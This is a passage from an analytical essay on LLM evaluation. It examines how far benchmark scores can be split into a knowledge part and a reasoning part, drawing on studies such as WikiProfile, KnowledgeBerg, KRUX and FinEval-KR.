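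GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview by 4.9 points on steps with the notes and by 14.5 points without them. If r is the score with notes and g is zero, dividing each model's score without notes by its score with them gives a rough k of 0.87 for GPT-5.5 and 0.75 for DeepSeek. On these assumptions, about four of the 14.5 points come from the difference in r and about ten from the difference in k.

But scores near 100% leave little room for models to differ, which may explain much of the change in the gap. With the notes, GPT-5.5 failed 4.9% of the steps and DeepSeek failed 9.8%, twice as many. Without the notes, they failed 17.4% and 31.9%, about 1.8 times as many. The relative gap hardly changed. The notes may have made the steps too easy to show how differently the two models reason. If so, the formula attributes to knowledge a difference that was partly due to reasoning.

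The ceiling can't be the whole explanation, though. Without the notes, the gap between the two DeepSeek models shrank slightly, from 6.5 points to 5.3, although their scores had more room to differ. The formula predicts this for models that lack about the same knowledge, because multiplying both scores by the same k shrinks the gap.

A ceiling also cannot turn a lead into a deficit. Gemini 3.5 Flash led Claude Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on steps with the notes and trailed it by 1.4 without them. On the 64 whole problems, it went from six ahead to four behind. This is the pattern in which the better-informed model overtakes the one that does more with what it is given. However, Gemini trailed by only four of 287 steps, and both models had a single run in each condition, so another run could easily erase that deficit. The shift from 14 steps ahead to four behind is harder to attribute to chance.

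### Why the notes helped

Hu and colleagues also examined what the notes contributed, using 31 steps that at least two of GPT-5.5, Gemini and Claude had failed without the notes and passed with them. They compared the programs, reproduced the calculations and traced each failure to where it began. They found four recurring causes among the failures attributable to the models, but did not report how often each occurred.

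Only one of the four is plainly missing knowledge, which is what k is supposed to measure. Models got specialised facts wrong, such as the photon's momentum transfer mentioned earlier.

Another cause was failure to reassemble a long derivation. Problem 32 concerns tiny particles that light holds in place, and its notes lead from the force between the particles to the Hamiltonian, the expression for the system's energy. Without the notes, the three models produced three incompatible Hamiltonians. Claude left out the stiffness of the optical trap, Gemini doubled it, and GPT-5.5 left out the way the particles shift one another's frequencies. A model could get the right expression by either remembering it or deriving it, so the failure could count against either k or r.

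Some models knew the method but made small programming mistakes. In problem 79, a simulation of molecules at a controlled temperature, they split the calculation into the right stages but halved a half-step twice or reused out-of-date forces. These mistakes lower r. The notes helped because the models could check their code against them.

The remaining cause is knowledge that made the models' answers worse. Problem 54 uses finite elements, a method that solves equations by dividing a region into small pieces, and the problem statement gives a non-standard form of the equations. All three models replaced it with the textbook form without saying so. The notes repeat the stated equations at the point where the model has to write the code, and this was enough to make the models use them. The problem statement already contained all the necessary information, and a model that didn't know the textbook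 form might have done better. The formula treats knowledge as an advantage whenever r is greater than g, so it can't account for a fact that causes a mistake.

The notes therefore raise r as well as k, and the rough values of 0.87 and 0.75 probably understate how much the models knew. The analysis also gives little evidence about why DeepSeek lost more than GPT-5.5, because it covered no DeepSeek programs and focused on failures that strong models shared. Hu and colleagues regard DeepSeek's larger losses, 21–22 points against 10–17 for the other three, as consistent with gaps in knowledge. That is plausible, but a model worse at rebuilding derivations would also lose more.

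### Rank changes when the source is supplied

Ranks change much more in *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026), a test of 9,045 questions whose answers are lists of facts from Wikipedia tables. One question is which Bruno Mars songs earned nominations for a choreography award in years when he was both performer and choreographer. Models answered first with the question alone and then with the Wikipedia page it came from. The score, F1, gives partial credit by combining the share of listed entries that are right with the share of right entries that the model listed.

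| Model | Question alone | With source page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6 | 84.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28.0 | 83.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.0 | 75.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.4 | 70.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 16.0 | 80.5 |
| Magistral Small 24B | 15.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 13.8 | 73.3 |

Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, trailed GPT-5.4 mini by 11 points when both were given only the question, but led it by almost five when they were also given the page. It also overtook Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and the smaller Gemma 4 26B-A4B rose from last to fifth among these seven models. Noise in the marking is far too small to explain these changes. A language model judged the answers, and when Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran had it re-mark three models' answers five times each, no score moved by as much as 0.2 points.

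It is less clear what the higher scores measure, because the page contains the answers. The model has to find the right table, apply the conditions in the question and copy out the matching rows, rather than combine facts it remembers. The result is good evidence that Gemma's low closed-book score came mainly from missing facts and not from an inability to filter them or write a list. It is weaker evidence that Gemma reasons better than GPT-5.4 mini in general.

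A model's advantage in knowledge also doesn't carry over from one subject to another. In *Knowledge before Reasoning*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked five models for the official numbers that classify 1,349 enzymes by the reactions they speed up. Given only an enzyme's sequence and some basic properties calculated from it, DeepSeek V4 Pro got 15.9% fully right and GPT-5.5 got 3.6%. With information about related enzymes, they scored 73.1% and 72.2%. The SciCode comparison involved nearly the same pair of models, but here DeepSeek had the advantage when the background was missing.

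The near-tie is weak evidence that the two models reason equally well. The added information included the classification numbers of the related enzymes, and a simple vote among the closest enzymes scored 72.3% without a language model. DeepSeek's closed-book lead also disappeared when the models chose the number one level at a time and could answer "unsure". DeepSeek fell to 4.7% and GPT-5.5 rose to 5.9%. DeepSeek often stopped early, and the scoring counted unfinished numbers as wrong. The researchers also suspect that memorisation explains DeepSeek's unusually high score in the original format. All these figures come from one run per setting.

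### Items that need several facts

Many items need several facts, but the formula treats the needed knowledge as a single thing that a model either has or lacks. The chlorate problem, for example, requires the identity of the metal, the composition of its oxide and two atomic masses. If a model has each fact with the same probability, independently of the others, k is that probability raised to the power of the number of facts.

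A small difference in knowledge can produce a large difference in score on a benchmark whose items each need several facts. If two models both have r = 0.9 and know 95% and 85% of the relevant facts, they score 85.5% and 76.5% on items that need one fact, a gap of nine points. On items that need three, they score about 77% and 55%, a gap of 22 points.

In practice the facts are not independent. A model that knows the atomic mass of aluminium almost certainly knows that of carbon, so a chemistry problem that needs both is barely harder than one that needs only one of them. The true k normally lies between the product and the chance of knowing a single fact.

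ListQA gives some idea of the size of this effect. Its simple questions ask for a list of names, while its complex ones also ask for details about each entry, such as who received an award and whether they won, and an entry counts only if the details are right. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0 on simple questions and 22.4 on complex ones with the question alone, and 86.0 and 82.8 with the source page. So for this model, most of the extra difficulty came from recalling more facts about each entry. The length of the list made little difference, usually one to three points, probably because each entry is scored separately.

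DINA also simplifies by giving a model that lacks one fact out of four the same chance of success, g, as a model that lacks all four. A solver who knows everything about the chlorate problem except the exact atomic mass of carbon could estimate it and choose the nearest option. Junker and Sijtsma describe an alternative statistical model, NIDA, in which each missing skill multiplies the chance of success by its own factor. If each factor is 0.3, missing one skill leaves 30% of the chance, and missing three leaves under 3%. *The Force Concept Inventory Across Continents* (2026), a study of a physics test for students, uses a more general version of DINA in which partial mastery can raise the chance of success and skills can interact.

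### When knowledge and reasoning are linked

The formula is true by definition if r is a model's success rate on the items for which it has the knowledge. It is risky to assume that r would stay the same on the other items if someone supplied the missing knowledge. It often wouldn't, because the topics on which a model lacks facts tend to be the ones it has practiced least.

Suppose half of a test covers common topics, where a model has k = 0.95 and r = 0.95, and half covers obscure ones, where it has k = 0.45 and r = 0.65. Its average k is 0.70 and its average r is 0.80, which multiply to 56%, but its actual score would be about 60% because it reasons best on the topics it knows most about. A tester who supplied all the facts would measure an r of 0.80, divide 60% by that, and conclude that the model knew about 75% of what it needed instead of 70%. If k and r are more closely linked in one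 model than in another, the comparison between the models will also be inaccurate.

Reasoning can also change what a model recalls within a single answer. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran re-ran some models with "thinking" switched on, which lets a model write out intermediate text before it answers. With no source page, GPT-5.4 mini's score rose from 27.0 to 36.2 and Gemma 4 31B's rose from 16.0 to 18.7, so the gap between them grew from 11 points to 17.5. GPT-5.4 mini's lists followed the required format slightly less often than before, so better formatting does not explain its gain. It also had no new information, so the extra text must have helped it recall facts it had failed to produce before, work some of them out, or discard wrong entries.

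## Stored facts, recalled facts and facts worked out afresh

A model has and recalls the knowledge an item needs with probability k. If thinking can raise k without giving the model any new information, it is less obvious that a score divides into a part due to knowledge and a part due to reasoning.

The case for dividing it rests on three premises:

1. Someone can list the facts that each item needs.
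2. A model either has each fact on the list or lacks it.
3. Whether it has a fact does not depend on how it reasons.

If all three hold, an evaluator can ask a model for every fact on the list, calculate k, and attribute most of the remaining errors to faulty reasoning. This seems about right for some facts. Few solvers could work out the half-life of an exotic isotope, so a model that never stored it will probably fail however well it reasons. The weights also stay fixed during the test, so thinking can't add anything to them.

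### Deriving a forgotten constant

Suppose an item asks how much heat a square metre of perfectly black surface radiates at 500 K. The usual method is to multiply the fourth power of the temperature by the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, σ, which gives about 3,540 watts. The list of needed facts would contain the Stefan–Boltzmann law and the value of σ, which Qwen3-235B got wrong.

But a solver who has forgotten σ can calculate it from Planck's constant h, Boltzmann's constant k_B and the speed of light c:

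σ = 2π⁵k_B⁴ / (15h³c²) = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W m⁻² K⁻⁴

Someone who has forgotten this expression too can get it by integrating Planck's law, which describes how much a hot body radiates at each frequency. They can also calculate the constant from measurements of the Sun, which gives off about 3.83 × 10²⁶ watts and has a radius of about 6.96 × 10⁸ m and a surface temperature of about 5,772 K. Dividing the power by the surface area and by the fourth power of the temperature gives 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ again.

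So a solver needs to know σ, or Planck's law and three other constants, or three facts about the Sun. An evaluator who tried to list all the alternatives would probably miss some. Which facts a solver needs also depends on how well it reasons. A model that can't do the integral may have to remember σ instead of deriving it.

When a model derives σ, it is hard to say whether it has succeeded through knowledge or reasoning. Deriving an answer from other information is reasoning in the sense used so far, but it also takes knowledge, though not the knowledge the item's author expected. In the formula for the expected score, the derivation belongs in g, alongside lucky guesses, if k is the chance of remembering σ, and in k if k is the chance of being able to supply σ. Either way, a quantity meant to exclude reasoning now includes some.

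### How WikiProfile tests encoding and recall

Facts that nobody could derive, such as the name of a band's bassist, make it easier to test the premise that a model either has a fact or lacks it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built WikiProfile, a benchmark of 2,150 such facts from Wikipedia. They selected facts that are hard to guess, have a single answer and don't change over time.

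They wanted to distinguish encoding (storing a fact in the weights) from recall (producing it when needed). One of the facts they test is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of another group. To test encoding, they give the model the start of the Wikipedia article, stopping just before Paterson's name. In one version the model continues the text, and in the other it answers a question about the missing name. Both versions resemble the context in which the fact probably appeared in the training data.

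To test recall, they take the article away and ask who the bassist was. They also ask the reverse question, which band Paterson formed. They word each question two ways, making four recall questions.

The model answers every question eight times and passes it if more than half of the gradable answers are right. A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either of the two encoding questions, and as known only if it passes all four recall questions. The researchers turn thinking off for the encoding test, because the model might otherwise work out the missing name. They run the recall test first with thinking off and then with it on.

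They tested 13 models: five from OpenAI, four of Google's Gemini models and four sizes of Google's open-weight Gemma 3. Every fact falls into one of five groups. The table shows the percentages for seven of the models:

| Model | Not encoded | Encoded but not recalled | Recalled only with thinking | Recalled directly | Inferred without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
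| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 14.0 | 19.0 | 20.3 | 43.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 and the two Gemini-3 models encode 95–98% of the facts. Without thinking, however, GPT-5 fails to recall 34% of all the facts despite having encoded them, and Gemini-3-Pro fails to recall 26%. Thinking reduces these figures to 12% and 11%. Across the models trained to think, thinking recovers 40–65% of the facts that a model has encoded but can't recall directly.

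Smaller models encode fewer of the facts. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of facts not encoded falls from 85% to 23%, while the share encoded but never recalled rises from 13% to 32%.

The definitions probably exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall, because a fact counts as encoded after one success in two but as recalled only after four in four. Without thinking, GPT-5 passed both forward questions for 83% of the facts it had encoded and both reverse questions for 74%, but all four for only about 65%. An ordinary benchmark item usually needs a fact in one direction. On such items, GPT-5 would fail to recall perhaps 17–26% of the facts it has encoded, which is less than 35% but still a large share.

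### Having a fact is a matter of degree

These results are hard to fit to a simple division between facts a model has and facts it lacks. A model may name the bassist when given the band but fail to name the band when given the bassist. GPT-5 could often recognise a name that it had failed to produce. When the reverse questions came with four options, it scored 90.7% on them, compared with 86.0% on the forward questions.

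Rarity has a similar effect. GPT-5 encoded 98.4% of the facts from the most visited fifth of the Wikipedia pages and 90.7% of those from the least visited fifth. Among the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 77.8% of the popular ones and 52.9% of the rare ones. A model can therefore score low on a benchmark of obscure facts even when it has stored most of them.

The results also depend on the pass mark. Under the usual majority rule, Gemini-3-Flash directly recalls 73.2% of the facts and Gemini-3-Pro 72.2%. Calderon and colleagues also tried a much stricter rule, which in effect requires all the gradable answers to be right. Gemini-3-Flash then drops only to 69.4%, but Gemini-3-Pro drops to 52.9%, so the gap between them grows from one point to more than 16. Neither rule is wrong, but an evaluator who wants the average score on a benchmark would do better to record how often a model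 produces each fact than to choose a pass mark.

### Why thinking brings facts back

Surprisingly, thinking helps with WikiProfile even though its questions don't require several steps. Calderon and colleagues found that it made the answers of models trained to think more consistently correct, which is evidence against the explanation that thinking makes answers more varied, so that one of them is more likely to be right. Thinking also recovered only 5–20% of the facts that a model hadn't encoded. It should have recovered many more if it helped mainly by letting models infer answers from other facts.

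The researchers call these recovered cases "inference without encoding". In *Empty shelves or lost keys?*, a summary for general readers, Calderon and Yona (2026) attribute them to educated guesses and to combining other stored facts. It is also possible that the model had encoded the fact but the two encoding questions failed to reveal it. Such cases are rare, at 1% or less for every model in the table except GPT-5-mini.

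A model that derives σ after forgetting it would belong in this group. The group would probably be much larger for physics or chemistry, where many facts follow from others, than for WikiProfile, whose facts the researchers chose partly because they are hard to guess. Its small size shows that models rarely infer facts like a bassist's name, but it is weak evidence about how often they infer formulas.

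The most likely explanation, according to Calderon and colleagues, is that thinking helps a model find a fact it has already stored. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested how this might work, using two sets of 1,000 short factual questions. They replaced Gemini-2.5-Flash's thinking text with the sentence "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This raised accuracy from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on one set, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on the other. With its own thinking text, the model averaged about 28% and 57%.

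So meaningless text provided most of the improvement in a single attempt. Part of that gain may come from the model performing better in its thinking mode. But writing the sentence once helped less than repeating it, which suggests that the extra computation also matters.

The content of the thinking also helped, most clearly when the researchers counted how often at least one of many attempts was right. They took the facts that the model had mentioned while thinking, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking turned off. This recovered most of the benefit. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal without thinking, but it gave the right name after reading a list of the first nine. After reading filler of the same length, it named the seventh king.

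Errors can spread in the same way. On one set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the thinking was correct, and 26.4% when at least one was wrong. Question difficulty explains some of this difference, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

A gain from thinking isn't necessarily evidence of reasoning. Repeating "Let me think" seems to involve no reasoning, since it derives nothing. Going through a list of kings resembles jogging one's memory, but it arguably involves some reasoning too, since the model has to keep count and use one fact to reach another. Comparing scores with thinking on and off doesn't separate recall from reasoning, because the same setting that lets a model recall more facts also lets it reason for longer.

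### Execution and knowledge bottlenecks

In *Knowing When Thinking Is Not Enough*, Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026) examine where a model's solution gets stuck. They stop the model partway through its work and let it finish from that point eight times. If any attempt reaches the right answer, they call the obstacle an execution bottleneck, meaning that the model can reach the solution but doesn't do so reliably. If all eight fail, they call it a knowledge bottleneck, meaning that the model can't reliably recall, reconstruct or use the information it needs.

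They applied this test to eight fairly small models, using competition mathematics and a version of GPQA without answer options. They also inserted short texts into failed solutions: prompts to double-check the work, relevant hints that didn't reveal the answer, and hints meant for a different problem. At knowledge bottlenecks, the relevant hints helped much more than the prompts to double-check, and the unrelated hints did little. Knowledge bottlenecks were also more common in science than in mathematics, as one would expect if they involve missing facts.

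But eight failed attempts are too few to show that a solution is out of reach. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success per attempt will fail all eight 43% of the time. Lee and colleagues examined 76 points from which Qwen3-4B had failed eight times, and found that it succeeded at least once from 28 of them within 64 attempts. They accept that the distinction depends on the number of attempts, and say it concerns what a model can reliably reach. Relevant hints still helped far more than double-checking in those 28 cases, which supports treating them differently from ordinary slips.

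For mathematical problems, the hints described the main strategy or the direction of the derivation. A model that fails eight times and succeeds after such a hint may already have had every theorem it needed and lacked only a strategy for using them, so its success doesn't show that a fact was missing.

The label can also be wrong in the other direction. In one of the researchers' examples, a small model had to find the turning force of the wind on an antenna made of cylinders, but it used the area of a cylinder's circular end instead of the area facing the wind (diameter times length). Two of eight attempts from that point succeeded, so by the rule this was an execution bottleneck. Yet when a stronger model supplied the correct area formula, all eight succeeded.

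The formula isn't hard to derive, since a cylinder seen from the side has a rectangular outline. In the two successful attempts, the model may have recalled the formula or worked it out, and counting right answers cannot show which.

A medical example fits the knowledge label better. The model failed all eight attempts at a problem about a patient with an artificial heart valve whose red blood cells were breaking down. When added text stated that a leak around such a valve is a common cause, the model chose the right next test in seven of eight attempts, although the text did not mention any test. Few models could have derived the fact about leaks from general principles.

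### When the list of facts is known

The idea of separate factors is more likely to hold when the facts an item needs are undisputed. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) contains 4,800 multiple-choice questions about 1,183 fixed lists, such as the 88 official constellations. One question is whether more parts of the digestive tract come before the stomach or after it, counting the eight parts named in training materials from the US National Cancer Institute. Three come before and four after, so the correct option is that the group after the stomach is larger by one.

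A model can fail such a question in three ways:

- Completeness: it doesn't produce the whole list, for example by leaving out the pharynx.
- Awareness: it doesn't notice that it needs the whole list, and judges the options by how plausible they look.
- Application: it has the list but miscounts or makes the wrong comparison.

Awareness does not clearly belong to either knowledge or reasoning. A model may be able to recite the list on request but fail to do so unprompted. This failure lowers k in the formula, but testing the model by requesting the list directly would not reveal it.

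Zhang and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models, first with the plain question and then with the correct list, an instruction to reason step by step, or both. The average accuracy was:

| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 31.9% | 33.9% |
| Step-by-step instruction | 34.1% | 46.8% |

Supplying the list raised accuracy by 6% with the plain question and by 37% with the step-by-step instruction. If knowledge and reasoning were separate factors, the two percentages should be about the same. Dividing the score without the list by the score with it, as in the earlier SciCode calculation, gives a k of 0.94 for the plain question and 0.73 for the step-by-step instruction. The same models would appear to lack 6% of the knowledge in the first case and 27% in the second. Allowing for blind guessing makes the two estimates differ even more.

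Most likely, models answering the plain question made little use of any list. They may have been choosing plausible options, in which case supplying the facts would hardly matter. When the researchers asked models to write out the lists, the completeness of a model's list was almost uncorrelated with whether it answered the related question correctly, which also supports this explanation. The researchers conclude that missing knowledge and faulty execution interact and cannot be fully separated.

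They also read 100 wrong answers from a stronger model, Gemini-3-Flash, which had scored 65.2% with step-by-step reasoning. They attributed 42 to completeness, 38 to application, 17 to awareness and 3 to format. So people can often identify what went wrong in a particular answer, even when they can't neatly divide the overall score by type of error. But each answer could have only one label, which hides cases where a model had an incomplete list and would also have miscounted a complete one.

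### What remains of the split

k can't be a fixed property of a model, because the comparison between GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 changes with the test. The two models encode almost the same share of the WikiProfile facts, 95.6% and 95.3%. Without thinking, GPT-4.1 recalls more of them directly, by 66% to 62%. If facts that a model gets only with thinking are included, GPT-5 leads by 84% to 77%. That last comparison is somewhat uneven, because GPT-5 was trained to think and GPT-4.1 was only instructed to reason step by step.

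Encoding is the most stable of these measures because it comes closest to describing what is in the weights. But a stored fact doesn't help a model's benchmark score if the model can't produce it during the test.

k is still meaningful for a model if the prompt and the thinking budget (the amount of text it may write before answering) are fixed. In *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised the recall of GPT-OSS-20B, a model that already reasons before answering, by 1.1% and 1.3% on two sets of factual questions, but didn't help on a mathematics benchmark. A larger budget is not always better. Gekhman and colleagues found that filler text helped up to about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) on one set of questions, and that longer filler helped less.

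With these conditions fixed, the split works reasonably well for facts that nobody can derive, such as names, dates and half-lives. An evaluator can ask for each fact several times under the main test's settings and use the results to judge whether one model's lead could come from recalling more of these facts. For constants and formulas that follow from others, it is better to measure whether a model can supply them at all, and to accept that the result includes some reasoning. In both cases, it is unsafe to treat the ratio of two scores as the amount of knowledge a model has, as the two KnowledgeBerg estimates show.

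## Testing with the missing knowledge supplied

To measure how much unstated knowledge affects a score, an evaluator can run the same items again with that knowledge in the prompt. Accuracy on the first run is the closed-book score, and accuracy on the second is the knowledge-supplied score. Evaluators usually attribute the gain to knowledge the model lacked, and the remaining errors to a failure to use the knowledge in the prompt.

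Running the same items with and without the missing knowledge keeps their difficulty and answer keys fixed, unlike comparing two different benchmarks. But a higher score with the knowledge supplied doesn't show whether the model never stored a fact or stored it and couldn't recall it, because the added text helps in both cases.

The usual interpretation also depends on demanding assumptions. The added text must be true and complete, and the answer key must be correct. Otherwise, some errors that reasoning could not have prevented will look like bad reasoning. The text must not affect the model in other ways, such as by distracting it or lengthening its reasoning. Most importantly, the text must supply only facts and none of the reasoning.

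This last condition is hard to meet. For the earlier item about the heat that a black surface radiates at 500 K, one note might give only the value of the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, and a second might add the Stefan–Boltzmann law. A third might tell the solver to raise 500 to the fourth power and multiply by the constant. The third note contains no facts beyond those in the second, but it leaves the solver only arithmetic to do.

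### Knowledge ingredients

Li and colleagues developed a method called KRUX that tries to supply facts without the solution. It has three steps:

1. A strong model, usually DeepSeek-R1, answers the question and writes out its reasoning.
2. DeepSeek-R1 reads this reasoning and lists every fact, definition or relationship in it that would make sense apart from the question. Each entry is a knowledge ingredient.
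3. The researchers put the list in front of the original question and give both to the model they are testing.

The knowledge ingredients for a school problem about doubling a recipe included both a fact (a gallon is 16 cups) and a procedure (how to convert a small unit into a larger one).

Li and colleagues checked for leaked answers by reading the ingredients extracted from 100 pieces of reasoning. They found no references to details of the question, no part of the final answer, and no facts that were absent from the reasoning. They also gave models ingredients extracted from the models' own reasoning. These made little difference to scores, whereas they should have raised them if the extraction step were adding outside facts or answers.

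The table gives results for two small models on GPQA and on part of LabBench, a set of questions about laboratory biology. Researchers trained the reasoning-tuned versions further to write long solutions.

| Model and prompt | GPQA | LabBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, question only | 35.3% | 32.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with its own ingredients | 34.2% | 30.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 47.2% | 41.4% |
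| Best reasoning-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, without DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 41.6% | 35.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, question only | 28.1% | 33.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with its own ingredients | 29.1% | 34.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 43.6% | 42.3% |
| Best reasoning-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B, without DeepSeek-R1's ingredients | 39.4% | 36.6% |

Li and colleagues report that the original models with DeepSeek-R1's ingredients beat the reasoning-tuned ones by at least 10% in relative terms. On GPQA, the scores were 47.2 and 41.6, a lead of about 13%, or 5.6 percentage points. Across the two models and two benchmarks, the lead over the best tuned version is about 4 to 6 percentage points.

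What the tuned models' prompts contained is slightly unclear, because the study reports the same figures elsewhere as scores with the models' own ingredients. This probably matters little, because one tuned version of Qwen scored 40.8% on GPQA in this comparison and 40.6% in a separate one without ingredients.

A bigger concern is that the lead depends on which model writes the list. When Qwen3-30B extracted the ingredients from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the lead on GPQA almost disappeared. The original Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.5% and its best tuned version scored 43.1%, while the figures for Llama were 39.5% and 39.1%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the original Llama still scored lower than its best tuned version even when DeepSeek-R1 extracted the ingredients.

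The finding that ingredients help is much more robust. Every model gained about 5 to 18 points on GPQA and MMLU-Pro from DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, whichever model extracted them. But these models all had fewer than 10 billion parameters. Today's leading models can recall many more of these facts without help and would probably gain less.

The tuned models also improved when given DeepSeek-R1's ingredients. With these, the version of Qwen trained on both maths and science scored 54.5% on GPQA, and the original scored 47.2%. This 7.3-point lead was about the same as the 6.6-point lead when each model used its own ingredients. If the ingredients equalised what the two models knew, most of the lead came from better use of knowledge. On MMLU-Pro, however, the lead shrank from 6.7 points to 2.8, so the tuned version's advantage there may have come partly from recalling more facts.

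### What training on maths alone changed

Li and colleagues trained the tuned versions in this last comparison themselves, on solutions that DeepSeek-R1 had written. They used one set of about 462,000 solutions to maths problems and another of about 512,000 answers to questions on science and related subjects. They trained some versions on only one set and others on both.

Training on the maths set improved scores on science questions, even though the set contained almost no science. Qwen's GPQA score rose from 35.3% to 39.5%, and Llama's rose from 28.1% to 36.2%. The training may have added useful mathematical facts, helped the models recall science they already knew, or improved their reasoning with the same facts.

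To test the first explanation, the researchers had a language model turn ingredients from the maths-tuned models' reasoning into multiple-choice questions, then gave the questions to the original and tuned models. On GPQA ingredients, Qwen's score went from 72.3% before the training to 73.0% after it, and Llama's went from 70.9% to 68.9%. On MMLU-Pro ingredients, the scores differed by at most one point. The training apparently did not add these facts, although picking a fact from a list is easier than recalling it while solving a problem.

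The researchers then gave the original models the ingredients from the tuned models' reasoning. On MMLU-Pro, Qwen scored 63.7% with these ingredients, up from 59.0% with its own, and Llama scored 53.9%, up from 47.7%. Qwen gained only 2.7 points on GPQA, not much more than the variation between runs with the ingredients in different orders. Li and colleagues conclude that the maths training helped the models recall relevant knowledge they already had.

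This is plausible, but the tuned models also solved more of the questions, and the lists taken from their reasoning may contain conclusions as well as facts. Another result from the study counts somewhat against a general improvement in recall. Among 88 difficult science questions without numbers, the original Qwen answered 11 correctly, the maths-tuned version 12 and the science-tuned version 21. The sample is small, but better recall of science should have helped on questions like these.

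### Adding knowledge in stages

*FinEval-KR* (Dou, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 200 finance problems in Chinese, each of which needs a single formula. The first version of the prompt gave only the question, the second added the variables and their values, and the third added the formula. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers replaced the missing information with a similar amount of irrelevant text.

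| Model | Question only | With variables and values | With the formula as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58.0% | 72.4% | 85.9% |
| GPT-4o | 64.5% | 80.5% | 92.5% |

Dou and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge is often the root cause of failure, but more than half of the improvement came from the list of variables, which adds no knowledge of finance.

In one problem, an investor puts 50,000 yuan into a fund at the beginning of 2022, and the investment is worth 67,000 yuan on 7 April 2025. The solver has to find the compound annual growth rate. The question also mentions three statistics that the solver doesn't need, including a dividend yield. The list gives a starting value of 50,000, a final value of 67,000 and a period of three years. The formula then gives

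(67,000 / 50,000)^(1/3) − 1

or about 10.2%. Both amounts were already in the question, so the list mainly tells the solver which numbers to use. Choosing them is part of the reasoning.

The list also includes an instruction missing from the question, which is to use three years as the period. The actual period is about 3.26 years, which gives a rate of 9.4%, so without that instruction a model that counted the days would give an answer that doesn't match the answer key.

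The formula by itself added 13.5 points for Qwen and 12.0 for GPT-4o. These figures may depend on the order of the stages, because a formula also shows which variables matter and might have helped more if the researchers had added it first.

In a larger test of 9,782 finance questions, the same researchers supplied knowledge only after a model had failed. A second language model, acting as judge, found the first wrong step and wrote down the knowledge that seemed to be missing, and the tested model tried again with this note. The judge attributed the original error to a lack of knowledge if the new answer was right or the first mistake came at a later step, and to reasoning if the model failed again at the same step. Finance experts reviewed the attributions and found 93% of them correct.

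GPT-4o answered 68.5% of the questions correctly. Its reasoning score, which leaves out the questions it failed for lack of knowledge, was 80.7%. It therefore failed about 15% of all the questions for lack of knowledge and 16% because of faulty reasoning. DeepSeek-R1, which got 87.0% right, failed about 7% for lack of knowledge and 6% because of faulty reasoning. For both models, missing knowledge accounted for about half of the errors.

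This is hard to reconcile with Dou and colleagues' conclusion that knowledge is no longer the main bottleneck for the best models. They base that conclusion on a separate knowledge score, which is the share of distinct pieces of knowledge in the test that a model did not miss. Most of the leading models score above 0.9. But a piece that a model misses in 50 questions lowers the score no more than one it misses once, so a few common gaps can cause many errors and hardly change the score.

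However, the method may attribute too many errors to missing knowledge, because the judge writes each note after seeing the mistake. In one case, a model calculated a monthly payment with the annual interest rate of 6% instead of the monthly rate of 0.5%, and the judge wrote that the calculation requires the monthly rate. The model may well have had this knowledge and made a slip, which the note then pointed out. The researchers also used a setting that makes answers vary between attempts, so some second attempts would probably have succeeded without a note, and retrying the same questions without notes would show how many.

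### Errors that remain when models have the intermediate answers

Even when given DeepSeek-R1's ingredients, Qwen2.5-7B answered more than half of the GPQA questions incorrectly, but some of these errors may not have been failures of reasoning. The ingredients can be false or incomplete, because DeepSeek-R1 can get a fact wrong or use one without stating it.

*Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested models with help that went beyond facts. A strong model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, divided each of 354 maths problems into a series of smaller questions, called milestones, and answered them. Six other models then attempted every problem with no help, with a "roadmap" that listed the milestones, and with the roadmap plus the milestone answers. They also attempted each milestone by itself. Each model had eight attempts at each task, and one correct attempt counted as solving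 it.

Each model could solve every milestone separately on some problems but never solved the whole problem, even with all the milestone answers in the prompt. The researchers call this a composition gap. It accounted for 33–48% of the problems, depending on the model, and was the most common type of failure for all six models.

These percentages do not apply to maths problems in general, because the researchers selected problems that suited the test. In an earlier round with a shorter limit on answers, one of the six models, Qwen3-8B-Base, had failed each whole problem eight times but solved every milestone at least once.

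GPT-5.5 reviewed the composition failures and found that 22–29% of each model's failures involved grading errors, such as an answer that the grading program could not read or a wrong reference answer. With these failures excluded, the composition gap covers 24–37% of the problems.

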